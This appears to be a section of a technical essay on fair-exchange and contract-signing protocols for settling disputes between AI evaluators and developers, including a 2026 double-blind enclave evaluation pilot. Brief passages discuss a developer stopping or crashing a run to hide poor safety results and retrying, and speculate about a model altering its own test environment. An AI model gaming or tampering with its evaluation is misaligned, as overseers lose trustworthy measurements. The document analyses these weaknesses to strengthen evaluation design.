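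Chadha and colleagues illustrate this with a stockbroker who offers shares to a buyer at a fixed price. The buyer commits to the purchase and then can't spend the money on anything else. He could go to the third party at once, but to avoid the cost and delay, he first gives the broker some time to reply. The broker uses that time to look for someone who will sell her the shares at the same price or less. If she finds a seller, she completes the sale. Otherwise, she tells the third party that the buyer never answered, and cancels.

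Chadha and colleagues point out that a patient party is at a disadvantage whether it moves first or second. In the 1999 protocol, the evaluator moves first and gets the advantage just described. But a patient evaluator is also at a disadvantage, during a different period. From message 1 until the evaluator aborts, the developer can choose either to have the third party convert the evaluator's promise or to ignore it.

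The longer one side waits before complaining to the third party, the more control the other side gains. A developer that complains after ten minutes gives the evaluator ten minutes to change its mind. If the developer waits a week, during which the two governments hold a summit, the evaluator can see how the summit goes before deciding whether it wants the settlement. But a developer that contacts the third party in every exchange is back to using an online third party, which optimistic protocols were meant to avoid. If complaints are expensive or look like accusations, parties will wait longer to make them and give the other side more control.

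Complaining quickly doesn't entirely remove the problem. Kähler and colleagues consider what happens when an abort request and a resolve request reach the third party at the same moment. The third party needs a rule for such ties. Cancelling the exchange puts the party that responded at a disadvantage, while completing it disadvantages the party that started. An adjudicator would have to choose one of these rules and announce it in advance.

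The theorem concerns protocols with a fixed number of rounds, and Chadha and colleagues warn that it may not hold for protocols that depend on chance in an essential way. *Computationally Sound Analysis of a Probabilistic Contract Signing Protocol* (Aizatulin, Schnoor and Wilke, 2009) proposes such a protocol. It achieves *balance*, meaning that neither side ever has an advantage, even if an attacker delays messages.

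For the other protocols, Chadha and colleagues conclude that the best anyone can do is keep the advantage unprovable. An abuse-free protocol therefore protects the developer's bargaining position with everyone except the evaluator. The evaluator can still choose whether to complete or cancel the exchange, and it can benefit from this power without proving it to an ally.

### When the outsider has other sources

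Kremer and Raskin (2002), in *Game Analysis of Abuse-Free Contract Signing*, found ambiguities in the original definition of abuse-freeness and proposed a stronger one. Chadha and colleagues ask whether the evaluator can pass on information from the exchange that would let an outsider *know* that the developer is taking part. Here "know" means that the developer is taking part in every possible course of events that would look the same to the outsider.

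Governments and newspapers act on much less than that. An ally may have noticed the developer's lawyers flying in for talks, or have a source in the company. If the evaluator then shows the ally a private contract signature, the ally knows that either the developer or the evaluator made it, and has to judge whether the evaluator would forge one.

Secure messaging raises the same question. WhatsApp and Signal use protocols that are cryptographically *deniable*, meaning that the recipient of a message can be sure who sent it but can't use cryptography to prove it to others. *Real-World Deniability in Messaging* (Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan, 2025) examined 140 Swiss court cases that used WhatsApp conversations as evidence. Someone questioned the legitimacy of the messages in only two cases, the judges always accepted the evidence, and deniability wasn't mentioned in any of the cases.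 The paper also summarises an earlier American study of 228 cases, which found no arguments based on cryptographic deniability.

Collins and colleagues conclude that deniability doesn't work in practice, and that designers should either make it work or stop claiming it. Leiken and Park (2025), in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, look at the same record and think the courts are doing their job properly. Letters, photographs and testimony have always been open to forgery, so courts learned long ago to give little weight to the mere possibility of it and to ask who is presenting the evidence, what that person stands to gain, and whether anything else supports it.

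Leiken and Park's account seems the more useful one for disputes between governments. They argue that how convincing a forgery must be depends on who is trying to convince whom, and they expect messages between politicians about national matters to get far more scrutiny than private chats. An evaluator's government that wants to ban a rival's model has an obvious motive to invent an admission. An ally that has caught that government exaggerating before may not be persuaded by a private contract signature, and a close ally would probably have believed the evaluator without one, so the cryptography matters most for audiences between these two.

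The protocol also hides what the parties said better than it hides the fact that they talked. Leiken and Park compare deniable messaging to a walk in the woods, where an observer may see two people go in but must rely on one of them to learn what they said. An ally may be quite sure that the developer and the evaluator have been negotiating, but it can't tell whether the developer admitted that its model took over a simulated power grid or only that it failed a minor test, because the evaluator can make a private contract signature on any text it likes.

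Public audiences may need to see for themselves that messages can be forged. In *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people who played jurors in a governor's bribery trial, with a screenshot of chat messages as the main evidence. About two-thirds of those who heard only a denial believed the screenshot. Among those who heard experts explain that there was no proof of authorship, or who learned of a tool for forging screenshots, at most 26 percent did. Trying the forgery tool persuaded people more than the experts did.

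A developer could borrow this idea and publish a small program that produces private contract signatures. Any journalist could use it, with their own key, to create an "admission" by the developer on any subject. It is uncertain how well this would work outside a courtroom. Reitinger and colleagues first piloted a scenario closer to the evaluation example, in which someone leaks a politician's messages to the press. The four participants struggled to decide whether they believed the denial, and wanted to know more about the politician and the political situation.

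The channel used to send a private contract signature can undo its protection completely. In 2016, someone leaked about 58,000 emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and the campaign suggested that they were doctored. Researchers then pointed out that mail servers such as Google's had automatically signed the messages to combat spam, so anyone could verify that they were unaltered. If the developer emails its private contract signature to the evaluator, its own mail server may well attach a signature that outsiders can check.

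The developer needs to protect the random number r just as carefully, because a hacker who steals it from the developer's files and also has the promise can prove that X contains 1, turning the promise into a public signature. The developer has to keep r until the exchange is over, but should delete it after a cancellation.

The evaluator could also make its evidence convincing by giving up its own ability to forge the developer's promise. Garay and colleagues describe an attack "from the beginning of time", in which the cheater, here the evaluator, creates its private key together with an outsider, so that each holds a part and neither can reconstruct the whole. The outsider would then know that the evaluator couldn't have made the developer's promise alone. The main defence is for the authority that certifies keys to make each owner prove, while cut off from outside help, that it knows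 its own key. Splitting a valuable key is also ordinary security practice, so the evaluator would have an innocent explanation.

Trusted hardware can now take the ally's place in this attack. In *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation*, Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2019) ran part of the Signal protocol inside an enclave on the recipient's device and had the hardware attest to the messages the enclave output. A sceptical outsider who trusts the chip maker can then verify what the sender wrote, and the sender can't detect this. Protocols that let the recipient forge messages with its own key, as private contract signatures do, resist this attack better, but they also fail if the recipient generates that key inside the enclave and never lets it out.

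The sender can demand an attestation that the key also exists outside the enclave. Gunn and colleagues show that such a defence works against an attacker who can change only the software on the recipient's device. They also prove that no defence works against an attacker who can install new hardware, unless the protocol stops authenticating the sender. That would make a promise to sign useless to the recipient, who couldn't tell who sent it. A government institute can install new hardware, so a developer that negotiates with one should probably assume that anyone who trusts the same chip maker could verify its provisional admission.

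## Third parties that err, collude or serve many parties: what formal analysis found

The fairness proofs for the 1998 and 1999 protocols assume that the third party follows its rules. An adjudicator of evaluation disputes would be an office with staff, backups and member governments, so it matters what happens when it makes a mistake or takes sides.

### Searching every state

Shmatikov and Mitchell's *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol* used Murphi, a tool originally written to check hardware designs. The user describes a small model of a system and a rule that must always hold. Murphi works through every state the model can reach and prints the steps that lead to any violation.

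They applied it to Asokan, Shoup and Waidner's lighter contract-signing protocol, which is based on hashed secret numbers. Suppose again that the evaluator starts and the developer responds. If something goes wrong, the third party either signs the two opening messages, which creates a replacement contract, or countersigns the evaluator's request to cancel.

The model includes an intruder who controls the network, and Shmatikov and Mitchell represent a cheating party by giving the intruder that party's keys. Because a cheater can send the third party new requests forever, they had to cap these at two per exchange to keep the number of states finite. The search also misses attacks that need more exchanges than the model contains, so a clean result isn't a proof. (A later paper, *Compositional Analysis of Contract Signing Protocols*, did prove properties of both this protocol and the 1999 one.)

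The search found no unfair outcome in a single exchange between honest parties, but it showed that the evaluator can't rely on being able to cancel. An intruder can delay the evaluator's abort request until the developer has replied, then forward the two opening messages to the third party. The evaluator then receives a contract instead of a cancellation.

When checking two exchanges, Murphi found a replay attack. The intruder records the evaluator's messages in March and resends them to the developer in April. The developer gives a fresh reply, receives the old secret number, and holds what looks like a new contract. The evaluator doesn't know about this contract, and the third party has no record of it because nobody contacted the third party. A date in the contract text might expose the replay, but two institutions that sign the same testing agreement every month could easily leave the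 date out. Shmatikov and Mitchell argue that the protocol should state that such a detail is required, rather than leave users to infer it.

A cheating developer can also produce two inconsistent contracts. It prepares two replies with different secret numbers, sends one and hides the other. Once it has the evaluator's number, it stops responding. The developer can then build a valid contract from the hidden reply, while the evaluator gets a replacement contract based on the reply it received. Both contracts have the same text, so the harm may be no more than confusion, but the protocol doesn't specify which one counts.

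Both attacks exploit the third message, which contains the evaluator's secret number but nothing that ties it to a particular reply. In the repaired version, the evaluator signs its number together with the hash from the developer's reply, and the fourth message changes in a similar way. Murphi found no further attacks of this kind in this version, even when the intruder could read all the traffic.

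Shmatikov and Mitchell then gave the intruder the third party's signing key. They counted the third party as accountable if a cheated party could always produce both a cancellation and a replacement contract for the same exchange, two contradictory documents signed by the third party. Their search found no case in which a cheated party lacked this evidence, probably because a cancellation must contain the evaluator's own signed request. An honest evaluator that has revealed its secret number never makes such a request, so the third party can't fabricate a cancellation to cheat it. This result assumes that something compels the third party to answer, because a third party that stays silent produces no contradictory documents.

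### A signature left with the third party

The 1999 protocol did worse. In *Finite-state analysis of two contract signing protocols* (2002), Shmatikov and Mitchell report that a negligent or corrupt third party can make it unfair, and that the victim can't prove who was responsible. Mitchell's lecture slides show the steps, which are as follows in the power grid example.

1. The evaluator and the developer exchange private contract signatures on the settlement.
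2. The evaluator asks the third party to cancel, and the third party confirms.
3. The developer, which has heard nothing, asks the third party to resolve. The rules require it to submit its ordinary public signature on the settlement.
4. The third party finds the abort record, correctly refuses, and sends the developer the cancellation. It still has the developer's signature.
5. The signature leaks to the evaluator.

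The evaluator can now show its allies a signed admission that anyone can verify. It can also add its own signature and claim to have a complete contract, while the developer has only a cancellation. A stolen backup would be enough to make this possible, even if the third party conspired with no one.

The developer cannot show what happened. The third party signed only the cancellation, which was correct. The leaked signature is the developer's own and looks the same as if the developer had sent it directly to the evaluator.

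Mitchell's version repairs this by having the developer send the third party its private contract signature instead of its public one. If the third party cancels the exchange but still gives the evaluator a signature that outsiders can check, it must first have converted the developer's private signature. The conversion and the cancellation together prove misconduct, as the original design intended.

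The 1998 protocol with verifiable encryption seems to have a similar weakness, because the developer hands over its secret before it learns whether the evaluator has already cancelled.

### Why the conversion has to be visible

The repair works only if people can tell a converted signature from one that the signer issued directly. The version of the 1999 protocol that hides the conversion would leave the developer where it was before, with a cancellation contradicted by what appears to be its own signature. A judge would probably conclude that the developer had signed.

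Many cryptographers nevertheless want conversions to be invisible. *Optimistic Fair Exchange in a Multi-user Setting* (Dodis, Lee and Yum, 2008) includes this property, called *ambiguity*, in its definition of optimistic exchange. Nobody can feasibly distinguish a signature completed by the third party from an ordinary one. The 1998 protocol also delivers signatures in their ordinary format, so nobody can tell from a signature whether the third party released it.

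Accountability seems to matter more than discretion for an adjudicator between rival countries. The adjudicator could reduce the stigma of a visible conversion by explaining that a crashed server is a good reason to request one.

A visible mark from the third party also matters on cancellations. Guttman (2009), in *Fair Exchange in Strand Spaces*, examined a protocol by Guilin Wang for exchanging a message for a receipt. In the original version, if the recipient asks for help after a cancellation, the third party only forwards the sender's abort request. A dishonest recipient can withhold its reply, get the key to the message from the third party, and then copy the sender's abort request off the network when the sender gives up. The recipient then has both the message and apparent evidence of a cancellation, and can decide later which to use. Guttman's fix has the third party countersign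 the request, so that a copy taken in transit is not evidence of a cancellation.

Even a genuine cancellation doesn't prove that no deal exists. In the lighter protocol, analysis with Murphi showed that a cheating evaluator can finish signing with the developer and then obtain a cancellation as well. Wang's protocol deals with a similar problem by having the judge ask the recipient or the third party whether a cancellation exists before accepting a receipt. This lets the main exchange finish in three messages, but, as Guttman notes, it makes the protocol less suitable where the third party may no longer be available when a dispute arises. If evaluators and developers relied on such receipts and the adjudicator lost its funding after five years, no judge could properly check the receipts.

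### Four signers

A settlement might need signatures from the evaluator, the developer and both of their governments. Three of these four parties could then conspire against the fourth.

With two signers, the third party never changes its first answer, but with more signers it sometimes has to. Suppose the evaluator obtains a cancellation but continues with the protocol anyway. The developer's government, which doesn't know about the cancellation, sends its signature in the last round, and the evaluator withholds its own. If the third party stands by the cancellation, the government has signed and gets nothing in return. The third party therefore has to overturn the cancellation, but it must not do so when the party that cancelled was honest and has already stopped.

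Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov (2005), in *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing*, checked two such protocols using Mocha, a tool that treats a protocol as a game and can determine whether a group of players has a winning strategy. In Garay and MacKenzie's protocol, three dishonest signers out of four could get the honest signer's signature and leave it with nothing. Two dishonest signers could cause one honest signer to receive every signature and the other to receive none, although the cheaters would gain nothing from this. They found no unfairness with one dishonest signer, or with only three signers in all.

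The flaw was in the rule for overturning cancellations. Garay and MacKenzie's third party keeps two lists, and Chadha and colleagues say the original paper never clearly explains what the second list means. They concluded that removing the flaw required completely changing the third party's procedures, and wrote a new version that passed Mocha's checks.

The other protocol, by Baum-Waidner and Waidner, passed the analysis. It runs in rounds, and each promise after the first round includes the promises from the previous round. The third party overturns its cancellations only if all of them date from at least two rounds before the new complaint. In that case, the complaint contains promises that the cancelling parties sent after contacting the third party, which the protocol forbids, so those parties must have cheated.

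If any number of signers may be dishonest, this protocol needs n + 1 rounds for n signers. In each round every signer writes to every other, which makes (n + 1) × n × (n − 1) messages in total. Four signers send 60 messages and ten send 990, even if nobody complains. The published steps of the Garay–MacKenzie protocol add up to 44 messages for four signers, and the two-party protocol needs four. If signers assume that at most one of them will cheat, they can run the Baum-Waidner and Waidner protocol in three rounds, which takes 36 messages for four signers. Software can handle any of these totals, but a group whose officials must approve each promise would struggle with 60.

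Researchers have since looked for shorter protocols. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues analysed one by Mukhamedov and Ryan with up to five signers and found no flaws. They also examined a family of protocols that designers can generate from minimal message sequences. These analyses, too, covered only small cases. Chadha and colleagues modelled only one exchange at a time, so their work would not have revealed a replay attack like the one in the two-party protocol.

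When a third party can overturn cancellations, a cancellation and a completed contract for the same exchange no longer prove that it cheated, since it may have overturned the cancellation for good reason. In the Baum-Waidner and Waidner protocol, the third party's answers carry round numbers, which should let an outsider check whether it followed the rule for overturning cancellations. An adjudicator that overturned decisions at its discretion would be much harder to hold to account.

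### One arbiter with many customers

Ordinary encryption and signature schemes that are secure for one user remain secure for many, but optimistic exchange schemes may not. Dodis and colleagues constructed one that is provably secure with one signer but fails when the same third party serves several signers.

The scheme uses a mathematical lock that lets anyone lock a number but only the third party unlock it. To promise a signature, the developer locks a random number and signs the statement together with the locked number. To complete the signature, the developer reveals the original number. If the developer refuses, the third party can unlock the number in the promise.

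Suppose the evaluator has the developer's promise but hasn't delivered its score report, and that it controls a front company. The evaluator writes the front company its own promise, for a purchase of office furniture, and copies the developer's locked number into it. The front company complains to the third party that the evaluator won't complete its signature on the furniture contract, and perhaps shows that it has delivered the furniture. The third party sees a valid promise and unlocks the number. The front company passes the number to the evaluator, which uses it to complete the developer's statement.

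The third party has followed its rules, and its records contain only a dispute about furniture. Putting the signer's name in each text doesn't help, because the evaluator's promise to the front company is genuine.

Dodis and colleagues designed the scheme as a counterexample, and they believe that earlier schemes, including the one by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, are safe with many users. The label in the 1998 protocol seems to block this particular trick. If the evaluator copied the developer's encrypted secret, the label would come with it, and the third party would decrypt only for someone who supplied what the label specified.

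In their own general construction, a complete signature has two parts, and the third party can supply the second only for the message in the original promise, so its answer about the furniture would be useless for the statement. But the construction also hides whether the third party supplied that part, so it lacks the accountability that the repaired 1999 protocol gained.

Dodis and colleagues also point out that the formal model of Asokan and colleagues did not consider a dishonest third party, so a scheme in which the third party held everyone's private keys could satisfy it. Their own definition requires that the third party be unable to sign a text for which the signer never issued a promise. An adjudicator should meet at least this requirement, since otherwise one of its employees could forge a statement the developer never made.

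### Dividing the third party

In 1997, Franklin and Reiter proposed a *semi-trusted* third party, which may misbehave on its own but does not conspire with either side. Each side splits the key to its document, giving one part to the other side and the rest to the third party, which checks the parts it receives and passes them on. The third party never has enough to read either document. But it takes part in every exchange, so it is not offline, and if it passes on one side's part and then loses its records, the exchange ends unfairly. A developer may also find the promise not to conspire the hardest to believe if the third party is based in the evaluator's country.

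Another option is to divide the third party's power among several institutions. With *verifiable secret sharing*, the developer can split its secret into five shares, any three of which can recover it, and encrypt each share for a different institution. The evaluator can check the encrypted shares without learning the secret. One corrupt institution could not then reveal the secret, and it seems that it could not block a legitimate complaint either.

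Küpçü and Lysyanskaya, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters*, proved that this doesn't work if the institutions decide separately and have no common deadline. Suppose one of the five secretly helps the evaluator. The evaluator asks two honest institutions to cancel the exchange, then asks the other two and the colluding one to complete it, which gives it the three shares it needs. When the developer complains, the first two refuse because they have recorded a cancellation, and the colluding one also refuses. The developer gets only two of the three shares it needs. The honest institutions all followed the rules, but none knew what the others had decided.

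Changing how many shares each side needs doesn't help. Suppose the evaluator needs e shares and x institutions collude with it, while the developer needs d shares and y institutions collude with it. To stop a cheating evaluator, d must be at most e − x, so that the honest institutions that helped the evaluator are enough to help the developer. To stop a cheating developer, e must be at most d − y. Both conditions can hold only if x + y is zero, so the exchange is fair only if no institution colludes with either side. Using five institutions is therefore worse than using one, because any of the five could be corrupted. Küpçü and Lysyanskaya found that contacting the institutions in a fixed order doesn't fix schemes in which any k shares are enough. They conjecture that schemes requiring particular combinations of institutions also fail, but could not prove it.

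The result changes when all parties share a deadline. In a protocol by Avoine and Vaudenay, nobody can ask for a cancellation, and the exchange expires if it isn't completed in time. The evaluator first gives the developer encrypted shares of its secret, and the developer responds with its own secret. If the evaluator then goes silent, the developer can collect shares from the institutions before the deadline. Each honest institution first demands the developer's secret and forwards it to the evaluator, so one honest institution among those the developer contacts is enough to protect the evaluator. With five institutions and a threshold of three, the protocol still works if two collude with the evaluator and two others with the developer. Küpçü and Lysyanskaya proved that no protocol of the same type can do better.

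This again makes it difficult to choose a deadline, and the institutions' clocks have to agree at least roughly. A developer that complains at the last minute might reach two institutions before they close the case and the other three after. It would then have given up its secret and received too few shares. The proof excludes this case by assuming that honest complaints arrive in time.

The institutions could also agree among themselves on a single answer before any of them releases a share. Küpçü and Lysyanskaya consider this inefficient, because the number of messages grows at least with the square of the number of institutions. They had peer-to-peer networks in mind, where the arbiters may be strangers with little computing power. For five public institutions that handle a few complaints a year, the extra messages would be a negligible burden, and this is probably the best way to divide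 the adjudicator's role.

An adjudicator made up of several institutions would be slower and more dependent on its members' records. If too few members respond, the others have to wait, and a complainant may miss the release date it was worried about. Standard agreement protocols for networks with no limit on message delay also require more than two-thirds of the members to behave correctly, so a group of five can tolerate only one faulty member. An honest institution that restores an old backup and loses the record of a cancellation also counts as faulty.

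## The 2026 double-blind evaluation pilot and the party that can stop the run

The examples so far start with a finished score report, which the evaluator and the developer only have to trade. But someone has to run the test first, and whoever controls the machine may be able to stop it before it produces a report. In the summer of 2026, Google and four partners ran a pilot that aimed to keep each side's secrets from the other, but one party could still switch the test off.

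### Private prompts and a private model

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small proprietary language model. Google supplied the model and the cloud infrastructure. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, which lets one organisation run code on another's data without receiving a copy of it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one evaluation with prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

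AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface sends such prompts to the developer in plain text and must rely on contracts and a promise not to log them. The evaluator could instead get a copy of the weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

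The model was a modest choice. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family, and it had been generally available for a year. It fit on a single Nvidia H100, a graphics processor that can be part of an enclave.

One earlier trial had used stand-ins for the secret items. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024 tested GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on five rows of a biology dataset. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes. The computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. In 2026, legal agreements and code review were again the main bottleneck. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the encryption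 hardware below 5 percent, citing Nvidia's measurements.

### How two secrets can share one machine

Enclaves are meant to protect one customer from a dishonest cloud provider, but two customers who distrust each other can rely on the same attestation, which contains a signed hash of the enclave's software. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with the old puzzle of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short open-source program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything. Each checks the signed hash to make sure that the enclave is running this program before sending in a balance.

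An AI evaluation is harder because each side may also have secret code. If the evaluator can't read the developer's code, it can't tell whether that code will leak the evaluator's prompts. But even secret code is built from elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The developer can therefore black out the confidential parts, as long as software checks that they use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can reach the network. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't send the prompts anywhere, even though it doesn't know what the code does.

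The full procedure has seven steps.

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and test code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off, but has no other special privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or prompts for the other to practise on.
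5. Each side uploads its real files and its code, with redactions if it wants them.
6. Each side receives the other's redacted code, with an attestation that the hidden parts use only permitted operations, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

In its own evaluation, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its staff grade them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few numbers, according to MINT Research, and nobody published a score.

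People graded the answers outside the enclave, so the hardware can authenticate at most the answers, not the grades. If Google disputed a grade, it would need to see the prompt and the answer, but the arrangement hides both from it.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states without qualification that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. The technical paper is more guarded. Rebuilding Gemini entirely from open-source components would have taken too much work, so some proprietary code remained that AVERI couldn't inspect and that the check against the permitted list didn't cover. AVERI knowingly accepted this and had to rely on the software around that code to keep the prompts in.

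The hashes were also less informative than they could have been. Outsiders can check what a hash stands for by rebuilding the program from its source code and getting the same hash. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes for Confidential Space, the operating system inside the enclave, but nobody outside Google can reproduce a build because each one includes private signing keys. Trask and colleagues explain that without a rebuild, a user can tell that the enclave is running some fixed software but not which software.

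Finally, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the customer. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* presents the system as protection against an untrusted operator. In the pilot, the cloud provider was also the developer, from whom the evaluator was hiding its prompts. Intel offers its own service for verifying Confidential Space, but that service compares against reference values from Google.

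There is no sign that Google read the prompts. But a government that wanted to use classified questions about cyberattacks would have to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests.

### What the off switch is worth

The paper has a single sentence on the host's power to switch off the enclave and doesn't discuss how someone might use that power. It also doesn't set out a procedure for a run that stops early or a result that one side disputes.

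MINT Research describes the machine as Google's enclave. Google Cloud says the person who runs a Confidential Space workload typically has full administrative control of the project, including its machines, disks and network rules. Even if AVERI had been the paying customer, Google would still have run the data centre. The enclave destroys its memory-encryption key when it stops, so any result not sent out by then is permanently lost.

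An offline third party could do little about a stopped run because, unlike an interrupted exchange under the 1998 protocol, it leaves no encrypted secret for the third party to open. An adjudicator could order another run, but the developer would have to cooperate.

If a run is stopped, the outcome might still be fair, strictly speaking, since neither side gets the result. This definition of fairness works well when both sides want the exchange to go through. A buyer and a seller both lose if their sale falls through, but a developer that expects a bad score may prefer no score. The evaluator therefore needs a stronger guarantee than fairness, that a run will produce a result once it starts. Cryptographers call this *guaranteed output delivery*, and enclaves don't provide it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which presents a similar system for testing models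 in enclaves, explicitly excludes denial-of-service attacks from the threats it defends against.

The value of being able to stop the run depends on what the host knows when it does so. A developer has usually tested its own model on similar subjects, so it may expect a bad result before the run begins. It could also learn something from how long the run takes. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests, and the model writes about 50 tokens (word fragments) when it refuses and 500 when it complies. A model that refuses every request writes 50,000 tokens, while one that complies with 300 writes 185,000. At 200 tokens per second, the first run takes about four minutes and the second about fifteen. A host that knows roughly how many prompts there are, and sees the run continue past ten minutes, can guess that the model is complying with many of them. The two sides could prevent this by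 padding every run to the same length.

The developer's own code runs inside the enclave and handles every prompt and answer, so padding wouldn't help against it. A list of permitted operations can stop that code from contacting the network, but not necessarily from crashing. In principle, a developer could write code that fails once the model has given too many harmful answers. The evaluator would see a technical fault, and the developer would ask to try again.

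Retries help a developer because a model's answers vary from run to run. A model with a 30 percent chance of passing has an 83 percent chance of passing within five attempts if the developer can stop every run that is about to fail. Developers already have a reason to select results this way. Trask and colleagues recount that one company, which MINT Research identifies as Meta, tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best score.

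Still, not every stopped run is cheating. Machines crash, disks fill up and budgets run out. Trask and colleagues also speculate that if a highly capable model tried to alter its own test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt.

The evaluator can also stop the run if it hosts the enclave. In AVERI's evaluation, Google depended on AVERI for the report, because only AVERI could read the answers once the run had finished. This is an ordinary delivery problem, which the exchange protocols can handle.

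### A computation that one side can finish alone

Two parties can also compute a joint result without an enclave. *Optimistic Fair Secure Computation* (Cachin and Camenisch, 2000) presents a protocol that keeps both inputs secret and involves a third party only if one side misbehaves or communication breaks down. The protocol builds on an older technique by Andrew Yao, which would produce a score as follows.

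1. The two sides write the test as a circuit of simple logic gates. The inputs are the bits of the weights and the prompts, and the output is the score.
2. The developer picks two random labels for every wire in the circuit, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. It encrypts each gate so that one label from each input wire unlocks exactly one label for the output wire.
3. The developer sends the encrypted gates and the labels that represent its weights. Because the labels are random, they don't reveal the weights.
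4. The evaluator gets the labels for its prompts by *oblivious transfer*, a procedure in which the receiver takes one of two items and the sender doesn't learn which.
5. The evaluator works through the gates and ends up with the labels for the score. To turn them into a number, it needs a small table that the developer holds.

In this basic form, the developer could encrypt the wrong circuit or keep the table to itself. Cachin and Camenisch address the first problem with proofs that show the transfers and encrypted gates are correctly formed without revealing their contents, and they use the third party to address the second.

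The third party's job is easier to see in a simplified ending modelled on the 1998 exchange. The developer sends the evaluator the gates and the table, with the table encrypted for the third party and a proof that it is the right one. When the evaluator has the labels for the score, it sends them to the developer. The developer can then read the score and should reply with the table. If it doesn't reply, the evaluator gives the third party the labels and the encrypted table. The third party decrypts the table for the evaluator and keeps the labels in case the developer never received them.

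The third party receives no weights or prompts. It could read the score, since it has both the labels and the table, but the two sides can prevent this by having the circuit add a random number only they know to the score. Herzberg and Shulman (2010), in *Oblivious and Fair Server-Aided Two-Party Computation*, likewise limit the third party to a decryption service that acts only after a fault. Pinkas, in *Fair Secure Two-Party Computation*, avoids a third party by releasing the result gradually, which again raises the problem of unequal computing power.

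None of these protocols forces the developer to take part. If the developer quits before sending the gates, neither side gets a score. But it has to decide before the evaluator has computed anything. After step 4, the evaluator can do the rest on its own computer, so the developer can no longer stop the run.

Unfortunately, the circuit for a large language model would be enormous. A model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs roughly 8 billion multiplications to write one token. If each multiplication takes about 100 gates that need encrypting, and each gate takes up 32 bytes, the developer would have to send around 25 terabytes per token. The labels are safe to use only once, so the next token needs another 25 terabytes. A test with 500 answers of 100 tokens each would require more than a million terabytes, not counting the proofs. The two sides also have to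 agree on the circuit, which would show the evaluator how the model is built.

A score, by contrast, takes up only a few bytes, so the two approaches could be combined. An enclave could run the model and encrypt the score, and the two sides could exchange the key under the 1998 protocol. The attestation would also let both sides verify that the ciphertext contains the output of the approved code, which the 1998 protocol alone can't do for a score report. The host could still switch off the enclave before the ciphertext left it, but switching it off afterwards wouldn't stop the exchange.

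### What a run could leave for a later complaint

Schnabl and colleagues cover what remains after the enclave shuts down in more detail than the pilot's paper does. In their design, the enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the result, and publishes it in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave checks that the model's hash matches the logged one and signs a statement linking the model's reply to the test. If the reply is harmful, the customer can take this second statement to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

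A system like this could replace the developer's signed promise that the tested model is the deployed one. But the developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves, and the prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed 8-billion-weight Llama model in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor, producing 1.84 tokens per second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five.

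The pilot's procedure and this design suggest several records that either side could keep.

| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation report | Genuine hardware loaded software with a particular hash, at a particular time | What the software does, if nobody can rebuild it; that the run finished |
| Hashes of the approved code, with both approvals | What each side agreed to run | What the uninspected parts do; that the test is a good one |
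| Hashes of the weights and the prompts | Whether a later rerun uses the same files | That customers use the same model; that the prompts are fair |
| Encrypted result, signed by the enclave | Which answers or score came out, once someone decrypts it | That people graded the answers correctly |
| Log of uploads and approvals | Who did what, and in what order | Why a run stopped |

An attestation report is only useful if someone checks it properly. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists what Google's version contains, including a value supplied by the requester and a field for whether debugging was off. The requester's value shows that the report is fresh. In a security review of Confidential Space, NCC Group (2025) warned that users might forget to check the field that distinguishes a production system from a debug version. The report also has an expiry time, because services use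 it to decide whether to release data that day. An evaluator that might complain six months later should keep the report with the public key needed to verify it.

The report's value as evidence also depends on who signed it. Google could hardly disown a report signed by its own service, so the report would be good evidence against Google. If AVERI claimed that the wrong software had run, the report would be weaker evidence in Google's defence, because Google's own service had signed it.

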